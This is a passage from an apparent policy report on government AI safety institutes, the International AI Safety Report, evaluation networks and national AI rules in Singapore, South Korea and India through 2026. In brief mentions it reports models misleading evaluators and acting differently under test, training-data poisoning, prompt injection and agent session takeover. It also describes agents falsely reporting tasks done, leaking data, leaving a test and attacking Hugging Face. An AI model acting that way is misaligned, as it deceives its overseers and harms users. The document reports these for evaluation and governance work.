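AISI is much larger than its American counterpart, CAISI, which by November 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. The comparison understates American capacity because CAISI can call on other agencies, as it did when the National Security Agency helped with its tests of o1 in 2024.

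A small institute can also do useful work if it has good access. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate that user. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to Burges Salmon.

Under the June 2025 plans, CAISI depended on voluntary agreements, as AISI does, but it also had orders to resist foreign regulation of American companies. AISI advises allied governments as well as its own and has published more openly than CAISI on loss of control.

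The larger difference between AISI and CAISI is how much influence their governments have over American developers. If Anthropic was responding to the White House's request when it kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the request worked without a new statute. An American developer needs its home government's goodwill for contracts, export permissions and much else, and Britain has far less to offer or withhold. AISI may therefore have to wait for the Americans to finish testing first, even though it can outspend CAISI eight to one.

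## The international report and the network of institutes, 2025 to 2026

Few allied governments have anything like AISI's budget or its access to unreleased models. Most of them learn about the newest systems partly through two joint efforts: the International AI Safety Report (the Report), which assesses the published science, and the Network, in which government institutes work out how to test models. Neither can demand documents from a company or make a government act. An American withdrawal therefore could not reduce their legal powers, but it could deprive them of expertise and make their findings easier to ignore.

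### Writing the Report

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support the Report, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK funds the work, and AISI runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024) describes an Expert Advisory Panel with seats for 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Governments nominate the members, who include civil servants as well as academics. China has a seat, although it does not belong to the Network, and Norway does not have a seat.

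According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. A combined draft then went to the panel, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept, so a government could criticize a passage through its nominee but could not delete it. Under the procedures, everyone should work toward consensus, and the Report may record dissenting views if differences remain.

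The Report does not recommend policies. This rule probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to nominate people to the same panel, since none of them has to defend a proposal at home. It also limits how ministries can use the Report. An official can learn from it how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, but not what rate is too high. The EU's code at least requires each developer to decide that, though it lets developers choose their own limits.

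The Report also relies on existing research, so it gives governments an organized account of what is already public. Biden's reporting duty, by contrast, would have required companies to tell officials about unpublished training runs and test results. The Report is quite useful to a ministry with two or three AI specialists, but much less useful to AISI.

### Two editions and two updates

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covers 13 types of risk, from biological attacks and loss of control to copyright infringement and the environmental cost of AI. Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote it. Their evidence was out of date before publication, because they stopped writing on December 5, 2024, and OpenAI then released early results for a model called o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he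 and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

Two shorter updates followed in the autumn because Bengio had decided that a yearly publication could not keep up. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered capabilities. It attributed much of the year's progress to training models to work through problems in steps. The best models could answer about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems in more than 100 subjects, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. The update also described a few laboratory studies in which models recognized that they were being tested and misled their evaluators.

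The second update, in November, covered safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). It reported that at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Some of the technical evidence was less encouraging. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could let an attacker trigger unwanted behavior with particular prompts. Models with published weights were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and techniques for making them resistant to misuse were still immature.

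The full second edition, published on February 3, 2026, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Governments that rely on this testing may therefore not discover a dangerous capability until customers have the model.

The October publication reported that leading systems could complete tasks that take a person over two hours, while the February publication put the figure for coding agents at about half an hour. The February figure is lower because it describes tasks that agents complete "reliably", whereas the October figure counts tasks that a model completes half the time. Parliament could get quite different impressions of what these systems can do, depending on which figure a minister quotes.

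The second edition also became outdated quickly. In AISI's tests two months later, Mythos Preview sometimes completed an attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. This result is consistent with the February estimate, which concerned reliable performance, but someone who had read only the Report would probably not have expected it.

### The American refusal

The United States had a seat on the panel from the start. Its nominee for the first edition was Saif Khan, then at the Commerce Department. The UK government's panel list for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated on July 4, 2025, names Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, in his place. At least on paper, the US was still taking part almost six months into Trump's term. The panel still had 30 countries in that November's update, but only 29 in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).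 The United States is the only country on the first edition's list that is missing from the 2026 list.

Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to back the second edition, though he said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions of it. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The administration may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international arrangements generally, as it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

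The second explanation fits the evidence somewhat better. The Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and the procedures allow for dissent. An official who disliked one finding could more easily have dissented from it than refused the whole document. But the feedback suggests that someone in Washington was reading the drafts closely, so an objection to the content remains possible.

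The Report's scope shrank between the two editions, in a direction the administration might have liked. The second edition has chapters on eight types of risk, down from 13. It dropped the chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on risks to human autonomy. According to Bengio, the team chose after consultation to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capabilities and leave broader concerns to other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel on AI.

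There is little reason to think American pressure caused this. The report kept its chapter on loss of control, a danger missing from CAISI's list, and the United States refused to sign anyway. British preferences are at least as plausible an influence, since AISI helps run the secretariat and had dropped bias from its own remit a year earlier. But Bengio's explanation may be sufficient on its own, because the UN panel covers many of the same topics.

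The Report lost a government lawyer but kept almost all its American expertise, and its authorship changed very little. The writers still included people from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and scientists at American universities, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, remained senior advisers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both editions, and OpenAI reviewed only the second.

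The loss probably matters more for how Americans use the Report. Panel members agree to share and promote the findings in their own countries, and after Warren no one in the US government had that job. Official promotion would be most useful in the US, which has the most frontier developers.

### What governments did with it

The clearest sign that officials used the Report comes from Britain, where the minister Peter Kyle cited the first edition when he renamed AISI. The Report gave him some backing for keeping loss of control within the institute's remit while he narrowed it in other areas. But AISI had studied that risk from the beginning and might well have continued without the citation.

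The report's influence on the EU code is harder to isolate. All four of the code's compulsory risks had chapters or sections in the report's first edition, but Bengio and Daniel Privitera worked on both documents, so the overlap could come from their involvement as easily as from the report's text.

The remaining evidence concerns what officials hoped the report would do. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that the second edition would inform discussions at India's AI summit that month. Kanishka Narayan and the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote forewords presenting it as a help to policymakers. None of this shows that a government adopted or dropped a rule because of the report. Bengio seems to have felt this gap between hopes and results. Transformer's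 interview with him, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), quotes him in its headline as saying that the ball is "in policymakers' hands", and he told the publication that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's 40 members published their first assessment in July 2026. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, they argued that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The second edition of the Report calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Although the US was unwilling to put its name to the Report, it sent a White House adviser to the UN discussions, where she stressed adoption and economic growth.

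### Three joint tests

The Network deals with the more practical problem of comparing test results. If the British and Japanese institutes test the same model and get different results, a government has to know whether the model behaved differently or the institutes tested it differently. The first joint test, in November 2024, showed that small differences in set-up can change a result. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. The third, which the Network published in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, covered AI agents, systems that plan actions and use tools to carry them out.

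Nine of the ten members took part in the third test, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The United States, which had turned its institute into CAISI six weeks earlier, did not. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan as the leaders. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

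Testers checked whether agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. For leaks and fraud, the evaluation report covers results in Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Developers often do most of their safety work in English, and a safeguard that works in English can fail in another language. A Kenyan institute is well placed to notice failures in Kiswahili that an American developer may never look for.

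Suppose a tester gives an agent access to an invented company's customer records and an email account. A message in Hindi then asks for another customer's home address. The agent replies that it cannot share personal details, but it has already emailed the address to the person asking. A tester who reads only the reply would record a pass. A simple rule could catch the address in the outgoing email, but it would miss a street name with a description of the house. A Hindi reader or a second AI model would probably have to check that case, and the second model may itself be weaker in Hindi.

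The exercise was mainly about method. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* gives its aim as a common approach to large-scale multilingual safety testing. It separately analyses how prompt wording and bugs in the test machines affect the cybersecurity results. Such details can have consequences outside the laboratory, as AISI's accident in July 2026 showed, when badly configured instructions contributed to agents leaving the test.

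The joint tests then appear to have stopped. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), which classifies what each institute did in the three exercises, found none published since. The Network published three joint tests in about eight months and none in the following sixteen. Its members kept testing models separately, and some may have compared results in private. But the public lost the only product that showed the institutes working on the same systems at the same time, just as agents were becoming much more capable.

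### San Diego and the new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. There it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. It mentioned the United States only as one of the ten members.

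The American institute had been the Network's first chair. A coordinator has no authority over the other members, but it can set agendas and draft documents, and AISI had far more staff for this work than CAISI. Newer institutes could also turn to the Network for help. Australia, for example, took part in the July test before it had an institute, and announced one that November.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarizes what the members agreed in San Diego. An evaluator should decide what a test is for before designing it, explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. Headline findings should make sense to people without technical training. Agreeing on these principles was a modest achievement, since most scientists would accept them for any experiment.

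Participants could not agree on how far evaluators should start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing they are measuring could lead to real harm. A risk model for biological weapons might specify which laboratory steps a beginner cannot manage alone, and the evaluator would check whether the AI model helps with those steps. Some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk. Participants also left open how much an evaluator should publish when the details could help an attacker.

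### The guidance from Seoul

Members returned to these points in Seoul in 2026, alongside another machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for third-party evaluators. The document covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping logs that let someone find errors later. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide from the agency that houses CAISI.

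The Report's November update illustrates why comparability matters. It found that attackers who inject malicious instructions into a model's input succeed about half the time if they have ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. An institute that tried once per case would then report a 7% success rate, while one that tried ten times would report 50% for the same model. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure, so the true single-attempt rate may differ. But two governments that compared the headline numbers would reach very different views of the danger.

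Three institutes wrote about questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, and recommended combining fixed rules, AI judges and human reviewers. Canada's institute favored publishing as much as possible about methods but withholding data on weapons and cyberattacks and details of successful jailbreaks.

Most members have far less money than AISI. France's institute advised them to identify the decision that a test will inform and to start with light testing, going deeper only if the first results suggest a problem. This is sensible advice for a small budget, but it is in tension with AISI's warning that July that cheaper tests can understate cyber risks. The French institute also wanted evaluators to make a test's limitations clear, which would help only if ministers read about them.

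### Did the new name keep the United States inside?

On one view, the renaming removed the Network's purpose. Governments had founded it as a group of safety institutes, and a year later the word "safety" was gone from its name. The British announcement mentioned trust, adoption and new jobs, and AISI wrote that the Network had "re-focused" on the science of evaluation. If the members test models without agreeing that they are measuring risk, the Network could end up producing benchmark scores that mostly help companies sell their products.

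Several facts count against the strong form of this view. The Network had always been a technical forum with no power to act on its members' findings. The joint tests had already stopped by the time the name changed, so the renaming did not end them. Singapore and Canada have kept "safety" in the names of their institutes. Guidance on drawing out a model's full abilities is also as useful for finding dangerous models as for ranking products.

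The other view is that the name change kept the United States in the Network. CAISI had dropped "safety" from its name six months before the Network did, and the wider NIST consortium of companies and universities dropped it in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. An American official could more easily justify belonging to a network for measurement than to one for safety. The US was still on the membership list after the Seoul meeting, although it had refused to sign the Report that February. However, no member has publicly said that the name was changed to keep the US in, and the US might have stayed anyway, as it had under the old name for the first ten months of Trump's term.

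It is also unclear how much the other members gained by keeping the US. They could build on NIST's guide, but NIST publishes its guides for anyone to use. The US had missed the last joint test. By November 2026 its institute had no head, as Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported, and the White House was bringing it under closer control. The clearest reason for doubt is that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AISI, although Britain coordinated the Network and the US was a fellow member.

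Staying in the Network may still be worthwhile if American policy changes again, because the institutes would not have to rebuild their contacts or agree on methods from scratch. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who runs Partnership on AI, called the Network one of the most tangible innovations of the AI summits and proposed linking its institutes with the UN's scientific panel. That would give countries outside the Network a say in what the institutes measure, but the institutes would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

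## Singapore, South Korea and India, 2025 to 2026

Singapore and South Korea, two founding members of the Network, took part in joint tests in 2025 and 2026. Singapore also persuaded American and Chinese researchers to agree on which safety research the world needs most, and South Korea brought into force a national AI law that places duties on developers of the most capable models. India did not belong to the ten-member Network and still had no working safety institute in October 2026, but it hosted that year's international AI summit and is one of the world's largest AI markets.

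### The Singapore Consensus

On April 26, 2025, ten weeks after the Paris summit, Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries to agree on a list of research problems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue, Ong et al., 2025) contains the resulting list. A committee of eight scientists had prepared the first draft. Three worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two (including Yoshua Bengio) at Mila in Quebec, and one at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

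The committee took its proposals from the International AI Safety Report and from research agendas published by AISI, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. It sent the draft to all attendees and revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments. The final text keeps to points of broad agreement. This method probably favors proposals that nobody strongly opposes, so the list is better evidence of which proposals are uncontroversial than of which matter most.

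The Consensus divides safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm would be. It includes better tests, forecasts of effects on society, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it that way, and verify that it meets the specification.
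- **Control** covers what happens after release, when people monitor a system and intervene if it misbehaves. It also includes tracking AI systems across the wider economy and preparing society for failures.

If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, assessment research would measure how much it helps a beginner. Development research might look for ways to train the model without the dangerous knowledge and check that the knowledge is missing. Control research would try to detect and block suspicious user requests.

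American and Chinese researchers could both join because the Singapore Consensus required little of their governments. Contributors took part as individuals, and their views did not commit their employers. The Consensus also excludes research on AI policy, so nobody had to take a position on export controls or regulation. It concentrates on "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that a developer could share with a competitor without much harm to its own interests. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but exchange information on aviation safety. Its first AI example is the risk threshold, the point at which a test result should trigger extra safeguards.

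The Singapore meeting included researchers from China, which does not belong to the Network. They worked alongside staff from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also sent people. The list of contributors includes nobody from the US AI Safety Institute, which was then waiting to learn what the Trump administration would do with it.

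Singapore repeated the exercise on May 18 and 19, 2026, with participants from 13 countries. In 2025 the Chinese contributors had come from universities and research institutes. The 2026 participant list also included staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and an official from India's technology ministry, but nobody from CAISI.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth area, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also gave more attention to developers' use of AI systems to supervise other AI systems, since people may then struggle to check whether the supervision works.

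A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires, so an agent that books travel cannot read the payroll. "Traceable identity" lets investigators find out which agent took an action and for whom. "Interruptibility" means people can stop an agent partway through a task. The report draws on the practices of leading developers and rules from the US, China, Singapore and the EU. Some principles are easy to apply with existing tools, but methods for managing many agents at once are still immature.

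Nobody has to fund or carry out the research on either list. The 2026 edition also weakens the case for relying on research alone, because it says developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. It concludes that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability, but it cannot propose a law to provide them because it excludes policy.

### Singapore's institute and its partners

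Singapore's AI Safety Institute has worked mainly through partnerships. On May 28, 2025, it signed a joint statement on safety cooperation with its French counterpart, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore's MERaLiON, Southeast Asia's empathetic Large Language Model, Breaks New Ground* (2025). The government release also announced a document matching Singapore's testing framework to NIST's guide on AI risk. Singapore was therefore still aligning its methods with American ones four months after Trump revoked Biden's order. Two months after the joint statement, its institute helped lead the Network's test of AI agents.

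The release of Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations in April 2026 made access to frontier models a more urgent issue. In June the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency responsible for much of Singapore's AI safety work, signed an agreement with Microsoft. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* describes plans for a white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators should get access to frontier models. Microsoft is an odd partner because it is not a leading developer in the way that OpenAI and Anthropic are, but IMDA said in The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that Microsoft has its own models and sells access to other developers' models through its cloud service.

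Singapore signed an international statement on AI in September. On October 13 K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said Singapore and many other countries were asking AI companies for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore's digital ministry the same day. The two plan technical exchanges on evaluating models, testing standards and responding to incidents, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*.

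Anthropic's agreement does not give Singapore priority access to models before their commercial release. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, confirmed this to The Business Times (*Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). He promised that Anthropic would share information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves Anthropic to judge what is responsible. Google DeepMind promised Britain more, although Britain's memorandum is not binding either.

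Singapore has more control over how local companies use the models. On October 14, IMDA announced a guide to testing AI agents and a scheme to accredit firms that test AI systems, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation would let a bank or hospital hire a government-vetted private tester, so a small institute would not have to examine every product itself. These testers can check how an agent behaves inside a bank, but they will normally see only the version of the model the bank has bought.

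### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, so it was not a response to the American change of course. The Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and commits the government to supporting the AI industry with research money, data centers and training. According to The Korea Herald's *Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI*, supporters believed that moving early would give Korea a say in global rules while the US was deadlocked and the EU was revising its own law. A law professor in Seoul told the newspaper that the effort felt like "a policy race for headlines".

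The Act regulates three kinds of AI. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users they are dealing with AI and label the output. "High-impact" AI covers ten fields in which mistakes could endanger people's lives or basic rights, including medical care, hiring, loans and nuclear power. Its providers need a risk management plan, human oversight, and a way to explain results to the people affected. The third category, high-performance AI, is aimed at frontier developers.

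A model can fall into this third category if its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the same as the general threshold in Biden's order and ten times the EU's. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that this number is only part of the Korean test, so a model that meets the threshold may still fall outside the category. According to Mondaq's *South Korea's New AI Basic Act*, the developer's two main duties are to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to run a risk management system that monitors for safety incidents and responds to them. The developer must also submit the results of this work to the government.

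In January 2026 the Korean government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the law's frontier safety duties, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The duties therefore applied to no American model when the law took effect, though the labeling rules did apply to American services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built much more capable models, including GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, and the January assessment does not show whether the duties cover them.

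Enforcement is also light. The science ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would advise companies rather than investigate or penalize them. After that, it will normally order a company to correct a violation and impose a fine only if the company ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). For a company with annual revenue of one trillion won (about $680 million), that is 0.003% of revenue.

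The science minister's power under Article 40 to order a company to "cease or correct" a violation of the Act matters more than the fine. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, reads this power as covering the safety duties of frontier developers as well as those for high-impact AI. A company that provides high-impact AI without the required safeguards could have to withdraw it in Korea until they are in place. Few governments outside the EU have such a power over an American developer's product. But the minister must base an order on an investigation, and the government has promised not to investigate during the grace period, so the power will remain unused until at least January 2027, and longer if the ministry extends the period.

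### The local representative

A law that covers foreign companies needs someone in the country who can answer for them. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and it requires large foreign AI companies with no address or place of business in Korea to name a local representative. Lee Su-kyung (2026), a lawyer, in *What Does a Domestic Representative Do?*, lists four criteria, any one of which is enough:

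- total revenue of at least one trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, about $6.8 million;
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year;
- an earlier fine under a particular provision of the Act.

OpenAI and Google met the criteria when South Korea's AI law took effect, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). Cho (2026) reported in *Could you be fined for AI content?* that officials expected the rule to apply to only a handful of global companies.

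An American developer with no Korean office that averages, for example, 1.2 million daily users in Korea at the end of 2026 must name a person or firm there as its representative, notify the science ministry and publish the representative's contact details online. If the developer's model falls under the frontier safety duties, the representative sends the ministry the results of the company's risk work. The representative can also ask the ministry whether a service counts as high-impact, and must help keep the safety documents for such a service accurate and up to date. The company is responsible if the representative breaks the law in doing any of this. A company that names nobody faces a fine of 20 million won, about $13,500, which does not rise for repeated violations.

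Naming a representative helps the ministry even if the fine is trivial, because officials know whom to ask for documents. But the representative can only pass on what the company supplies. The rule also stops applying to a company that opens a Korean office, as Anthropic did in June 2026, although the ministry can then deal with that office.

A separate consumer law may prove stricter. In November 2026 Korea's Fair Trade Commission issued guidelines that require large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, Google and Apple, to appoint a legal representative by January 21, 2027. Lee Min-hyung (2026) reported in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* that companies that fail to comply may face immediate investigation. The representatives will handle consumer disputes and regulators' questions, so the requirement adds little to frontier safety.

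### Pressure to change the Korean law

Korean legislators began trying to amend the Act within months. They introduced nine bills between June 22 and August 3, 2026, according to *From Managing High-Risk AI to Looser Labeling* (Ahn, 2026). One, from the opposition legislator Kim Sung-won and colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This would address the Act's main weakness on frontier models by letting officials act on what a model can do, without waiting for it to meet the technical criteria. Another bill would make companies define in advance what an AI agent may do. Others would instead loosen regulation by relaxing the labeling rules or giving companies more freedom to use training data.

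In September, when leading American developers called for slower AI development, the Korean press reexamined the Act, as Yoon (2026) did in *The US 'AI Slowdown' Debate Catches Fire*. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, said that Korea was in no position to slow down and should concentrate on responsibility. His ministry was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hoped to finish in January 2027, according to Seoul Shinmun's *'AI Responsibility' for Harm to Life and Safety* (2026). Companies had asked the ministry only about ten times whether a service counted as high-impact. The law may have affected few of them so far, or many may have decided for themselves that it did not apply.

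On November 6 the presidential committee on AI strategy adopted common rules for new AI legislation. Under these rules, ministries should normally amend the Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. Defense and national security, which the Act excludes, will get separate legislation. The committee also gave a new task force on superintelligence until June 2027 to identify ten additions to the national AI plan, according to Segye Ilbo's *Government Unifies Standards for AI Legislation*. By December 2026 Korea had a frontier safety law and several proposals to strengthen it, but had not yet enforced it.

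### Korea's institute and its agreements

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. It tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. For most, it published the model's name and the subjects of the tests but no results. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *An End to 'Blind' Evaluations* that some in the industry thought the institute was reluctant to reveal how Korean models compared with those of the big American companies. The secrecy had also led some people to question what the institute was achieving.

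In June 2026, South Korea's institute published its first detailed report, on tests it ran with Singapore's institute to see whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks did not necessarily handle data safely. Some reported a job as finished even though they had not used the tools it required. The report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so companies cannot use the results directly to choose between products. The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, promised to publish as much as possible in future unless the company concerned refuses, which leaves companies with a lot of control over what is published.

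The institute's access depends on Korea's agreements with three American developers. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026, and the institute signed its own with OpenAI on June 17. According to Park's *OpenAI Strengthens Safety Cooperation with Korea* (2026), the OpenAI agreement added safety to a partnership that the ministry and the company had begun in October 2025. It made Korea the fourth country with such an arrangement, after the United States, Britain and Japan (IANS, *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI and the institute agreed to share testing methods and to evaluate models with the institute's Korean-language data.

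The ministry's agreement with Anthropic, announced on June 18, grew out of a meeting between Bae and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at India's AI summit in February. Asia Today's *Pursuing a Global AI Safety Alliance* lists the agreement's tasks as attacking autonomous agents to find their weaknesses, testing for misuse in Korean, and quickly sharing information on cyber threats. These tasks are useful, and Korean testers are better placed than a team in San Francisco to do some of them. But the reported terms of the three agreements do not include a promise to hand over models before release.

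Korea's best access to a restricted model went to a different agency, the Korea Internet & Security Agency. In June 2026 it joined the program through which Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organizations, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. The program was meant to find and fix flaws in software, not to determine whether the model itself was safe.

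### India's institute and the AI Impact Summit

India announced a national AI safety institute in January 2025, but 21 months later it still did not formally exist. The plan was a "hub and spokes", with the technology ministry at the center and companies and research institutions around the country doing much of the work. The ministry advertised for a director in May 2026. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, said that 13 safety projects were in place and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution".

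In the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square, a policy initiative, wrote that India had no body dedicated to testing models before companies released them to Indian users. As a result, Chaudhuri wrote, nobody could independently check whether a system was safe in Indian languages, and the armed forces had no trusted tester. Chaudhuri also warned that India had a seat in most international discussions but brought little evidence of its own to them. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, similarly complained to Ayush that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Chaudhuri was slightly more hopeful, noting that work on Indian benchmarks had begun.

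India had more success as a diplomatic host. It held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from February 16 to 20, 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. The name moved further away from the first summit's focus on "safety". The Atlantic Council's *Safety should be front and center in India's vision*, written before the meeting, explains why. The Indian government saw AI as perhaps the last chance for poorer countries to become rich before their populations grow old, and it wanted them to have data, computing power and skills. Safe and trusted AI was one of the agenda's seven themes, called "chakras", alongside subjects such as inclusive growth and human capital.

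Safety advocates wanted safety to have a more central place than that. Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, did call at the summit for collective efforts to reduce AI risks and said that human safety and dignity must remain central. He also cited India's high ranking for AI adoption and talent, and plans to retrain its technology workers. The meeting between Bae and Amodei had a more concrete result for safety work, as it led to joint testing plans four months later. A summit with a broad agenda can still help safety work by bringing ministers and developers to the same city.

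At home India has relied on voluntary measures. In its November 2025 guidelines, the technology ministry asks companies to follow principles such as transparency and accountability. Existing laws on data protection and online services cover some AI harms. Deccan Herald's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* reports critics' objection that this leaves gaps, including the lack of mandatory impact assessments. A year after the guidelines, Mint's *AI governance* found progress on several of their recommendations. In April 2026 the ministry had set up a group to coordinate policy between ministries, and a committee of experts to give technical advice.

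Binding rules became more likely in the second half of 2026. Vaishnaw said that the government had decided how it would regulate AI and would publish a consultation paper the following month. It would cover safety, cybersecurity and the spread of benefits, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. Shrivastava said that India needed proper regulation, citing Mythos and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also objected to the United States and China settling safety rules between themselves after their September summit, and argued that India should take part in the talks as a leader of the Global South.

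### Access, law and independence compared

By the end of 2026 the three countries had developed quite different strengths:

| | Singapore | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to models** | Agreements with several companies; Anthropic's gives no priority access before release | Agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic; its cybersecurity agency can use Mythos | No public body dedicated to testing models |
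| **Legal power** | Guides, testing tools and accreditation of testers | Orders to stop or correct violations, with small fines; grace period until at least January 2027 | Voluntary guidelines; consultation paper promised |
| **Institute's capacity** | Helped lead the Network's test of agents | Tested 42 models in 16 months | Director's post advertised in May 2026 |
| **Independence from Washington** | Works with American and Chinese researchers | Develops its own large models | Favors open-weight models but imports its chips |

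None of the three countries can force an American developer to hand over an unreleased model. South Korea has the strongest law of the three, but developers cooperate with its institute under separate agreements. If OpenAI ended its agreement, the ministry could still enforce the labeling rules, but the institute would lose its joint testing with the company.

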